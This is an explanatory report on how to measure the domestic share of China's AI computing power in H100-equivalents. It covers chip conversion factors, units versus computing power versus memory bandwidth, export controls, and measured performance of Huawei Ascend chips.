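# Measuring the domestic share of China's AI chips in H100-equivalents

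## What the domestic share measures

The domestic share of China's AI chips is the percentage of the country's AI computing power that comes from Chinese-designed chips. Analysts usually calculate it by converting every chip, Chinese or foreign, into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the American chip that AI developers used most widely in 2023 and 2024, and adding up the results. The share comes up mostly in debates about US export controls, which have limited the chips China can buy since 2022. The controls affect the share by keeping foreign chips out and, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* points out, by giving Chinese firms a reason to make their own.

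### Who makes an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mostly huge numbers of simultaneous multiplications and additions. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). About half of the 20 million were Nvidia's. Huawei's chips made up roughly 6% of the units in 2025. Much of the public evidence on China's chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

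Several companies help produce each chip. The designer draws up the circuits. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs chips and has other companies manufacture them. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, designs the Ascend line, and Cambricon, a Beijing chip company, designs a smaller range of accelerators.

A foundry then builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, which are cut into many separate pieces called dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. SMIC is the largest foundry in mainland China and the main alternative for Chinese designers that US rules have cut off from TSMC.

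The finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. China's main hope for a domestic supply is CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary computer memory. HBM is the most expensive component in an AI chip, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest constraint on world production as of late 2025.

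The last step is packaging, which joins the logic dies and the memory into one unit. TSMC does this itself for most leading chips. Elsewhere in the industry, the wafers often go to a specialist contractor. MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* describes how the contractor probes and tests each wafer after it leaves the foundry. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips, so a designer with plenty of logic dies but too little memory can sell few chips.

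Most published figures use the domestic designer share, which counts a chip as Chinese if its designer is Chinese. An Ascend chip therefore counts even if its memory came from South Korea. The domestic production share is stricter and counts a chip only if its logic dies and memory were also made in China. Below, "domestic share" alone means the designer share.

### The share as a formula

Every chip model gets a conversion factor, the number of H100s to which one unit is equivalent. The share is then:

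Domestic share = sum over domestic chip models of (units × conversion factor) ÷ sum over all chip models of (units × conversion factor)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, converts each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. This ratio is about 2.3 for Google's TPUv7, so a million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100e.

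The weighting matters a great deal. Suppose that a country has only two kinds of chip, with the invented figures below.

| | Domestic chip | Foreign chip | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Price per unit | $20,000 | $30,000 | |
| Revenue | $12 million | $12 million | 50% |
| Conversion factor | 0.5 | 2 | |
| H100-equivalents | 300 | 800 | 27% |

The domestic share could accurately be reported as 60% by units, 50% by revenue or 27% by computing power. The revenue share is higher than the computing share because the domestic chip costs $40,000 per H100e and the foreign one $15,000. The same gap will appear in any market where buyers pay more for domestic computing power, for instance because they cannot get enough foreign chips. Market research firms tend to count units or revenue, so their percentages can be well above a share measured in H100e without either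 being wrong.

In the same example, if imports fall from 400 foreign chips to 100, the domestic share by computing power rises from 27% to 60%, even though domestic output has not changed and the country's total has dropped from 1,100 H100e to 500. A rising share is therefore weak evidence of rising production unless the total is also given.

In real data, too, China's share of AI chips depends on whether it is measured by units or computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites an Epoch AI finding that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number and about 10% by computing power. If both percentages cover the same chips, the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The report attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to the export rules.

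### Shipments, stock, ownership, location and access

The formula leaves open which chips go into it. Published figures use at least five different answers, often under the same phrase, "China's compute".

Shipments are the chips delivered in a period, usually a quarter or a year, while stock is all the chips accumulated up to a date. A break in supply affects shipments at once but the stock only slowly. If a country has 1 million H100e of foreign chips and 200,000 of its own, and in the following year imports stop and domestic designers deliver 300,000, the domestic share of that year's shipments is 100%, while the domestic share of the stock rises from 17% to 33%. Worldwide, the lag is fairly short because supply grows so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If shipments had always grown at that pace, the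 latest twelve months would make up 60% of the stock. China's supply has been much more erratic, so its shipment and stock shares can differ for longer.

For its stock figures, Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, which can be some time before anyone switches them on. It makes no explicit deduction for retired chips, but this probably introduces little error while the stock is growing quickly.

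The share of the world's AI computing power that Chinese companies own is a separate measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it was just over 5% at the end of 2025. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, but leaves out smuggled chips, Cambricon's chips and anything Chinese firms rent abroad. The same announcement says that Huawei overtook Nvidia "in the past year" as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. This wording fits shipments better than stock, so the claim may not apply to all the chips in China.

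A count by location includes only chips that are physically in China, whoever owns them. It excludes servers that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia, which a count by owner would include. In May 2025, China held 15% of world cluster performance and the United States about three-quarters, according to Epoch AI's database of large computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind it, estimates that the database covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. The paper still judges the split between countries to be broadly representative, but this is harder to rely on for China, where some owners have good reason not to publicise their chips.

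Access is the widest of the five, since it includes every chip that Chinese companies can use, even those they rent in other countries. It is also the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership rather than usage, and notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. Access is the relevant quantity for questions such as how large a model a Chinese company could train. Rented chips are mostly foreign designs, so including them lowers the domestic share.

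### Export controls and China's own limits

The supply that goes into all these counts has followed decisions in Washington and, increasingly, in Beijing.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | US | Tightens the limits to catch the A800 and H800, slower versions that Nvidia had made for China |
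| December 2024 | US | Extends the controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a chip |
| April 2025 | US | Requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China; loosens the policy later that year |
| August–September 2025 | China | Discourages purchases of the H20 and, according to press reports, tells large internet companies to stop ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D |
| January 2026 | US | Allows case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 |
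| During 2026 | China | Withholds approval for large-scale H200 imports |
| November 2026 | US | Requires licences for chips used in data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China |

These measures move the domestic share in different directions. A limit on finished foreign chips shrinks the denominator and raises the share, whichever government imposes it. The memory rule of December 2024 tends to reduce the numerator, because Chinese designers need HBM and have trouble getting it in China.

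The H200 shows how much can depend on a single approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that by mid-November the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and had put a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on the way. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

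The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March. Nvidia then reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing to approve imports, and announced a restart in the middle of that month.

Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $34,000 a chip, the H100's launch price, $2.4 billion buys about 70,000 units, which is in line with the reported deliveries. The Hong Kong stockpile would be worth some $20 billion at the same price, so most of it cannot have come from that quarter's sales. Either Nvidia sold the chips earlier, or it has not booked them as sold, or the reported number is too high.

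Whether those 600,000 chips count as being in China depends on whose rules are used. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing's import approval applies at the mainland border. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so the stockpile comes to about 600,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e through 2025, which it puts at roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of around 2 million H100e. If 40% of that total were domestic, adding the Hong Kong chips would cut the domestic share to 31%.

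The newest US rule covers remote access to chips. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, presents it as bringing the treatment of remote computing into line with existing controls on physical shipments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes its terms. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies where a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. US export rules calculate this measure by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. Data centres that already serve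 such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. If the rule holds, rented foreign chips will make up less of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and the domestic share measured by access will rise even if Chinese factories produce no more chips.

### China's part of the world total

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so they appear in customs records when they are exported. The US share was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78% of newly acquired computing power.

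The 10% is about twice the ownership figure of just over 5%. Smuggled chips could account for much of the difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100e. The estimated 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips is nearly 4% of that, and adding this share to the ownership figure gives about 9%. Chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei might supply some of the rest. The match may be partly luck, though, because the two estimates cover different periods and smugglers try to keep their shipments out of customs records.

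All of these figures are China's shares of the world total, and they count both Chinese and foreign designs. The domestic share is the fraction of that 10% that comes from Chinese designs. If it were one half, Chinese designers would have supplied about 5% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, not counting any chips they exported.

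## Converting chips into H100-equivalents from published specifications

To calculate how much of China's computing power comes from Chinese-designed chips, an analyst needs a factor that converts each chip model into H100-equivalents. The factors come from the peak speeds that chip makers publish, or from press reports when a maker publishes none.

The H100 became the unit informally. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would own about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, or around 600,000 "H100 equivalents" including its other chips (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Meta (2024) gave nearly the same total that March when it described its new computing clusters. Epoch AI released its database of chip sales, which uses the unit, on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Stanford's AI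 Index also reports world capacity in H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* applies the unit to the computing power each AI developer uses, whoever owns the chips. Total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, usually gives the same ratios.

### The basic rule

With the H100's speed filled in, Epoch AI's rule is:

Conversion factor = peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

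SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100 at 1,979 dense FP8 TFLOP/s. One TFLOP/s is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and one PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s. TOPS is the equivalent of TFLOP/s for operations on whole numbers.

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. AI chips multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in one combined step, which by industry convention counts as two operations. Some technical documents count each combined step as one operation, so their figures need doubling before they go into the formula.

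"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* explains that longer formats are more precise but take more storage and computation, and that AI developers have been moving to shorter ones. The relevant formats are FP16 and BF16 (16 bits), FP8 and INT8 (8 bits) and FP4 (4 bits). FP formats are floating-point, which means that each number has its own scale and can be very large or very small. INT8 stores evenly spaced whole numbers. Epoch AI accepts either FP8 or INT8. It chose 8 bits because it understands that developers now widely use 8-bit formats to run models and that the major laboratories also train with them.

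### Dense and sparse ratings

A dense rating assumes that the chip performs every multiplication. Some chips can skip some multiplications when a table of numbers contains enough zeros in a regular pattern, and their makers often advertise a second, "sparse" speed that is twice as high. Developers get this speed only if they first trim the model to fit the pattern.

Dividing a chip's sparse rating by the H100's dense rating doubles the conversion factor. For example, Meta described its two H100 clusters, about 48,000 chips in all, as having 200 exaFLOP/s of FP8 performance with sparsity (an exaFLOP/s is a million TFLOP/s). Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI computing hardware, used the exact number of chips to calculate a dense figure of 97 exaFLOP/s. Dividing the 200 exaFLOP/s by the H100's dense speed would give about 101,000 H100s instead of the actual 49,000.

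This mistake is easy to make when a press report gives only a speed. A Chinese chip reported at "1,000 TOPS" could count as 0.51 or 0.25 H100e, depending on which kind of rating the reporter copied.

### Chips without FP8

Huawei's Ascend 910C has no circuits for FP8, so the conversion has to use another format. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes the company's 384-chip system, lists FP16, BF16 and INT8 as the formats the chip's computing engines support.

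There are two ways round the gap, and Epoch AI has used both.

Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia divides the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's, which is 989 TFLOP/s. Published figures for the 910C are 780 and 800 TFLOP/s, which give 0.79 and 0.81 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's sales database uses INT8 speed instead. Epoch AI found no published INT8 speed for the 910C, so it assumes about twice the 16-bit figure, or 1,500 to 1,600 TOPS, which gives 0.76 to 0.81. The two methods agree because the INT8 speed is estimated from the 16-bit speed, so their agreement is not evidence that the INT8 speed is right.

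Nvidia's older A100 is a better test because its 16-bit and INT8 speeds are both public. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on high-precision arithmetic with Ascend chips, lists the A100's 16-bit speed as 312 TFLOP/s. The A100's INT8 speed is 624 TOPS. Dividing each by the matching H100 figure gives 0.32 in both cases.

Huawei maintains in its paper that INT8 can match the computational efficiency of native FP8. The claim is more convincing for running a trained model than for training one, because training produces values of very different sizes, which evenly spaced whole numbers represent poorly. If a developer trains in FP8 on H100s but has to use 16 bits on the 910C, the relevant ratio is 780 ÷ 1,979, or 0.39. The usual factor of about 0.8 therefore assumes that developers can use the same precision on the 910C as on the H100.

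### Total processing performance

US export rules avoid choosing one format. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) as:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The factor of 2 follows the industry convention for counting operations, and datasheet speeds already include it. The rule sums the dense speed across all the processing units on the chip and uses the number format that gives the highest result. Its main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits.

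The H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing a legal TPP limit by this number converts it to H100e. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China, allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, or 1.33 H100e, if their memory bandwidth is also under a limit. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 at almost ten times the current TPP thresholds. That fits the lower threshold of 1,600, which covers chips with high performance for their die area, but the H100's TPP is only 3.3 times the main threshold.

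If a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length is halved, its TPP is the same in every format, and dividing TPPs gives the same factor as dividing 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI considers this the usual case, but Nvidia's B300 is an exception because its designers gave it extra 4-bit capacity. The 4-bit speeds below and the Ascend 950's 8-bit speed are the ones Epoch AI uses. The B300's 8-bit speed is Nvidia's rating for the standalone chip.

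| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| 4-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 13,500 | 2,000 |
| 8-bit speed × 8 | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| 4-bit speed × 4 | 54,000 | 8,000 |
| Factor from 8-bit speed | 2.27 | 0.51 |
| Factor from TPP | 3.41 | 0.51 |

Going from 8 to 4 bits doubles the Ascend 950's speed and triples the B300's, so one B300 is worth 4.5 Ascend 950s by the 8-bit rule but 6.75 by TPP. If a country had a million Ascend 950s and 100,000 B300s, the domestic share would be 69% by the 8-bit rule and 60% by TPP.

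The main text of Epoch AI's Huawei comparison describes its unit as a ratio of TPPs, but a footnote gives the formula as dense FP8 speed divided by 1,979. The two methods produce the same result for Huawei's chips but different results for the B300, so anyone combining Epoch AI's figures with others should use the footnote's formula.

### Conversion factors for the main chips

The table applies the 8-bit rule where an 8-bit speed is available and the 16-bit substitute otherwise. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

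| Chip | Working | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 ÷ 1,979 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 ÷ 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | TPP of 2,368 ÷ 8 = 296; 296 ÷ 1,979 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 ÷ 1,979 | 2.27 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 ÷ 1,979 | 2.27 |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | 256 ÷ 989 (16-bit) | 0.26 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280 to 400 ÷ 989 (16-bit) | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500 to 1,600 ÷ 1,979 (assumed INT8) | 0.76–0.81 |
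| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 ÷ 1,979 | 0.51 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 ÷ 1,979 (disputed) | 0.26 |

The H800 has a conversion factor of 1.00 because Nvidia slowed its links to other chips but left its peak 8-bit speed unchanged. The H20's factor is only 0.15 because Nvidia cut that speed. Nvidia restricted the H20's memory much less, so the factor understates the chip's value for work that depends on memory bandwidth.

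Nvidia sells most B200s and B300s in GB200 and GB300 systems. According to Epoch AI, each chip is rated 10% higher in these systems, which raises the conversion factor to about 2.5.

Measured by 8-bit speed, the Ascend 950 is worth 0.51 H100e and the 910C is worth 0.79, although Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip. The 950 has native FP8 and FP4, which the 910C lacks, and its 4-bit speed exceeds the 910C's assumed INT8 speed. But Huawei also shrank the chip's two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably to get more working dies from each wafer, and this lowered its 8-bit speed. A count of units would not show that drop. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which 430,000 are 910Cs and the rest are versions of the 950. At these conversion rates, they come to about 880,000 H100e, the total that Epoch AI reports.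 Its unit estimate is 88% higher than for 2025, but the computing power is only about two-thirds higher.

### The Siyuan 590

The speed of Cambricon's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, is uncertain. Epoch AI collected four public descriptions of it. The last column below shows how many H100-equivalents 400,000 chips would represent under each description.

| Reported specification | Working | Conversion factor | H100e from 400,000 chips |
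|---|---|---|---|
| "80% of an A100" | 0.8 × 0.315 | 0.25 | 101,000 |
| 512 TOPS at 8 bits | 512 ÷ 1,979 | 0.26 | 103,000 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 4,493 ÷ 15,832 | 0.28 | 114,000 |
| 345 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 345 ÷ 989 | 0.35 | 140,000 |

The figures cannot all be right. TPP is a chip's highest product of speed and bit length across its formats, so a 16-bit speed of 345 TFLOP/s would make the TPP at least 345 × 16 = 5,520, well above the reported 4,493. A TPP of 4,493 implies an 8-bit speed of 562 TOPS if 8-bit is the chip's best format, and a lower one if it is not.

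Epoch AI uses the 512 TOPS figure, which comes from a press article, because its rule is to use an 8-bit speed. The 16-bit figure arguably has better support. It appears on a slide that a Chinese news outlet attributed to a keynote by Cambricon's co-founder, and Epoch AI marks it "likely" while giving the TPP and the A100 comparison only medium confidence. If Epoch AI divided 16-bit speeds for the Siyuan 590, as it does for the 910C in its Huawei comparison, the factor would be 0.35, about a third higher than 0.26. The 0.26 is best read as a cautious estimate, and 0.35 as a plausible alternative.

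The dispute has had little effect on China's total so far. Cambricon sold roughly 110,000 of these chips in 2025, which is 28,000 H100e at the lower factor and 38,000 at the higher one.

The Ascend 910B has a wider range of published specifications and a larger installed base. At 280 TFLOP/s, 400,000 of them equal 113,000 H100e, and at 400 TFLOP/s they equal 162,000. If the only other chips in the country were foreign ones equal to 200,000 H100e, using the higher figure instead of the lower would raise the domestic share from 36% to 45%.

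### Carrying the uncertainty into a total

For Huawei, Epoch AI handles these ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different inputs. Each run draws a quantity and a speed for each chip model from their ranges, converts them into H100e and adds up the results for all the chip models. The median total is the estimate, and the central 90% of totals form the 90% interval.

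Epoch AI samples the 910B's 8-bit speed from a range of 560 to 800 TOPS and the 910C's from about 1,500 to 1,600. It also uses a range for the number of each chip.

| Year | Ascend 910B (H100e) | Ascend 910C (H100e) | Total (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 | 40,000 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 460,000 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |

The 2024 interval runs from 28% below the estimate to 33% above it, and the 2025 interval from 15% below to 17% above. The 2025 interval is narrower partly because Huawei moved to the 910C, whose published speeds are much closer together.

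The midpoint of the 910B's range corresponds to 340 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, slightly more than the 320 that most sources quote. Using 320 instead would lower the 2024 figure for 400,000 910Bs from about 138,000 H100e to 129,000. Part of the range reflects real differences between versions of the chip, so the average across all versions is probably not close to either end.

Counting more chips does not reduce this kind of error. If the assumed speed of the 910B is 10% too high, the estimate for the 910B is 10% too high in every year, and adding 2024 to 2025 does not cancel any of the error. The model should therefore use the same draw of the chip's speed for both years in a cumulative total, because independent draws would make the interval too narrow.

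The intervals also depend on the input ranges. The 910C's narrow range depends on the assumption that its INT8 speed is about twice its 16-bit speed. If the true multiple were 1.5, the factor would fall to about 0.6 and the 2025 total to roughly 420,000 H100e, below the bottom of the published interval. Epoch AI gives single estimates for Cambricon, without intervals that would reflect the disagreement over the Siyuan 590.

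## What measured performance and memory bandwidth change

The standard conversion compares chips by their peak arithmetic speed, which a chip reaches only if data arrives from its memory fast enough. Data usually arrives fast enough in some kinds of AI work, but in others the chip spends most of its time waiting for it. In those cases, memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, better predicts its actual speed.

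### Arithmetic and memory in practice

A language model answers a prompt in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory again. It also reads the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far.

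Nvidia's H20 compares very differently with the H100 in the two stages. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). Nvidia rates the H20 at 4.0 TB/s, 1.2 times as much, but the H20 has only 0.15 times the H100's 8-bit speed. Suppose each chip runs a model with 50 billion one-byte weights for a single user. To generate each token, the chip reads all 50 gigabytes of weights and performs about two operations per weight, or about 100 billion in total.

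| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for one new token | 0.05 ms | 0.34 ms |
| Reading the weights once | 14.9 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Arithmetic for a 10,000-token prompt | 0.5 s | 3.4 s |

In this example, the H20 generates text about 20% faster than the H100 but takes nearly seven times as long to process the prompt. Training is more like prompt processing, because the chips work through large batches of text at once.

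The H20 loses its lead over the H100 in decode when each chip serves many users at once. The chip can read the weights once and use them to generate a token for every waiting user, so adding users adds arithmetic but no weight reads. In this example, the H20 falls behind above about 44 users per chip. The threshold is higher for long conversations because the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each user.

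LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a DeepSeek-R1 service designed around the H20's lopsided specifications. Engineers ran prefill on groups of eight chips and decode on groups of sixteen, aiming for response times typical of high-end chips.

Huawei has designed chips around the same division between prefill and decode. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies, so both count as 0.51 H100-equivalents. The 950PR, meant for prefill, has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the 950DT, meant for decode, has 4 TB/s. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei made two versions because high-bandwidth memory was scarce, and that the 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower kind.

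### The share by memory bandwidth

The domestic share can also be calculated using memory bandwidth instead of peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, gives unit counts, based largely on Epoch AI's data, for Huawei's chips and for legal sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The table below compares its H100e totals with the same chips' total bandwidth, in multiples of one H100's bandwidth.

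| Chip | Units | H100e | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Total bandwidth (in H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 1.6 | 287,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 3.2 | 621,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 2.0 | 118,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 2.0 | 72,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 3.35 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 4.0 | 1,785,000 |
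| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 | 3.3 | 3,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 | 5.3 | 51,000 |
| **Huawei's part** | | **60%** | | **30%** |

Some of these bandwidths are better supported than others. Epoch AI puts the 910C's bandwidth at double the 950PR's. The H800 has the same memory as the H100, and the other Nvidia and AMD figures are the manufacturers' usual ratings. The 910B's bandwidth is assumed to be half the 910C's, because the 910C joins two similar dies. If it were between 1.2 and 1.8 TB/s, Huawei's share would be 28% to 31%. Nvidia also sold a version of the A100 with about 1.6 TB/s, but using that figure for every A100 and A800 leaves the result at 30%.

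The H20 accounts for almost all of the difference between Huawei's 60% share by arithmetic and its 30% share by bandwidth. H20s provide about half of the foreign chips' arithmetic and 83% of their bandwidth. Without them, Huawei's share would be 75% by arithmetic and 72% by bandwidth. The 30% figure therefore depends heavily on the estimate of 1.5 million H20s and on how many of them still do useful work.

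Counting smuggled chips would narrow the gap. They are mostly H100s, H200s and B200s, whose bandwidth relative to an H100 is equal to or somewhat higher than their relative arithmetic speed. Adding ChinaTalk's median estimate of 452,000 H100e would reduce Huawei's share to 43% by arithmetic speed and, if the smuggled chips' bandwidth is also equivalent to about 452,000 H100s, to 26% by bandwidth.

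Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's newest chips on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B300 has 4.5 times the 8-bit speed of Huawei's 950DT but twice its bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, which converts to about 1.15 million H100s by bandwidth if each chip has its rated memory. Epoch AI does its own bandwidth conversion for the Huawei chips that use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, estimating them at 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 1.4% and 3.2% of Nvidia's output. By arithmetic speed, the same chips come to about 0.5% and 1%. Epoch AI attributes the difference to memory bandwidth improving more slowly than arithmetic speed across the industry, which leaves a company several years behind with a smaller gap in bandwidth.

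The choice of unit also affects comparisons with revenue. At Epoch AI's rough prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar. In a market with only these two chips, the domestic share by revenue would equal the share by bandwidth and be well above the share by H100e.

### The Inference Performance Index

A comparison based only on memory bandwidth leaves out arithmetic speed and the links that connect chips when a model is too large for one. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index tries to account for operations per second, memory and communication between chips when comparing hardware for inference, the running of trained models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index on 9 November 2026.

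Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data to estimate world capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per H100e therefore rose by about 77%, so newer chips improved more in memory and links than their H100e ratings suggest.

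Including memory in the index could raise or lower China's domestic share. It would probably raise the H20's rating well above 0.15 of an H100, which would lower the share. But it would probably also narrow the gap between the 950DT and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, and that would raise the share as 950DTs replace older Ascends.

### Measurements of the Ascend 910C

All of these units rely on rated specifications, and ChinaTalk warns of considerable uncertainty about whether Chinese chips perform as their makers claim. Most published measurements come from Huawei or from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory that uses both Huawei and Nvidia chips.

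In early 2025, the press reported that DeepSeek had found the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance in inference. The chip's rated arithmetic performance is about 79% of an H100's, and its memory bandwidth is 96%. If the 60% figure held for all work, the 910Cs made in 2025 would be worth about 350,000 H100e instead of 460,000. But it is a single ratio, reported without the response time or number of users, and both can change the result a great deal.

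In its own test, Huawei ran DeepSeek-R1 on its CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked 910Cs. Each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second in prefill and generated 1,943 tokens per second in decode, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds between tokens. Lowering the limit on that wait to 15 milliseconds, which gives each user much faster text, reduced output to 538 tokens per second per chip.

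Huawei compared these results with published ones for the H100 and H800 after dividing each by the chip's rated speed. The 910C achieved 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOP/s in prefill and 1.29 in decode, both higher than the Nvidia results. This ratio measures efficiency, so a slower chip can score higher. The 910C also has about a quarter more memory bandwidth per rated TFLOP/s than the H100, which helps in decode. The Nvidia results came from other teams using different software, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

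Huawei's ratios also imply an INT8 speed of about 1,500 TOPS for the 910C, found by dividing the chip's output by its efficiency. This is the bottom of Epoch AI's assumed range.

### DeepSeek's measurements of the Ascend 950DT

Better evidence appeared on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The company also published figures from its live service on the 950DT. The Chinese news report *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026) gives an average input of about 98,000 tokens, a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token, and a speed of 138 tokens per second for each user after that.

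The report gives two prefill speeds per chip, 26,030 and 929,600 tokens per second. The larger figure includes prompt tokens that the system had already processed and stored. These made up 97.2% of the input, so hardware comparisons should use the smaller figure.

DeepSeek put the revenue from an Ascend chip at 117.9 yuan per hour and that from an unnamed competitor's chip at 318.1 yuan. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) inferred from the hardware listed in DeepSeek's code that the competitor was Nvidia's B200 or GB200. If DeepSeek applied the same token prices to both, an Ascend did 37% as much work as the Nvidia chip. That is much more than the 22% implied by their 8-bit ratings but less than the 50% implied by their bandwidth. Other reported remarks by DeepSeek in 2026 were less favorable to the Ascend, equating about four of them with one Blackwell chip.

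DeepSeek's charts show how the ratio depends on load. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a commentary in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reads the decode data points off those charts. Both chips ran in groups of 64, with the same model and settings.

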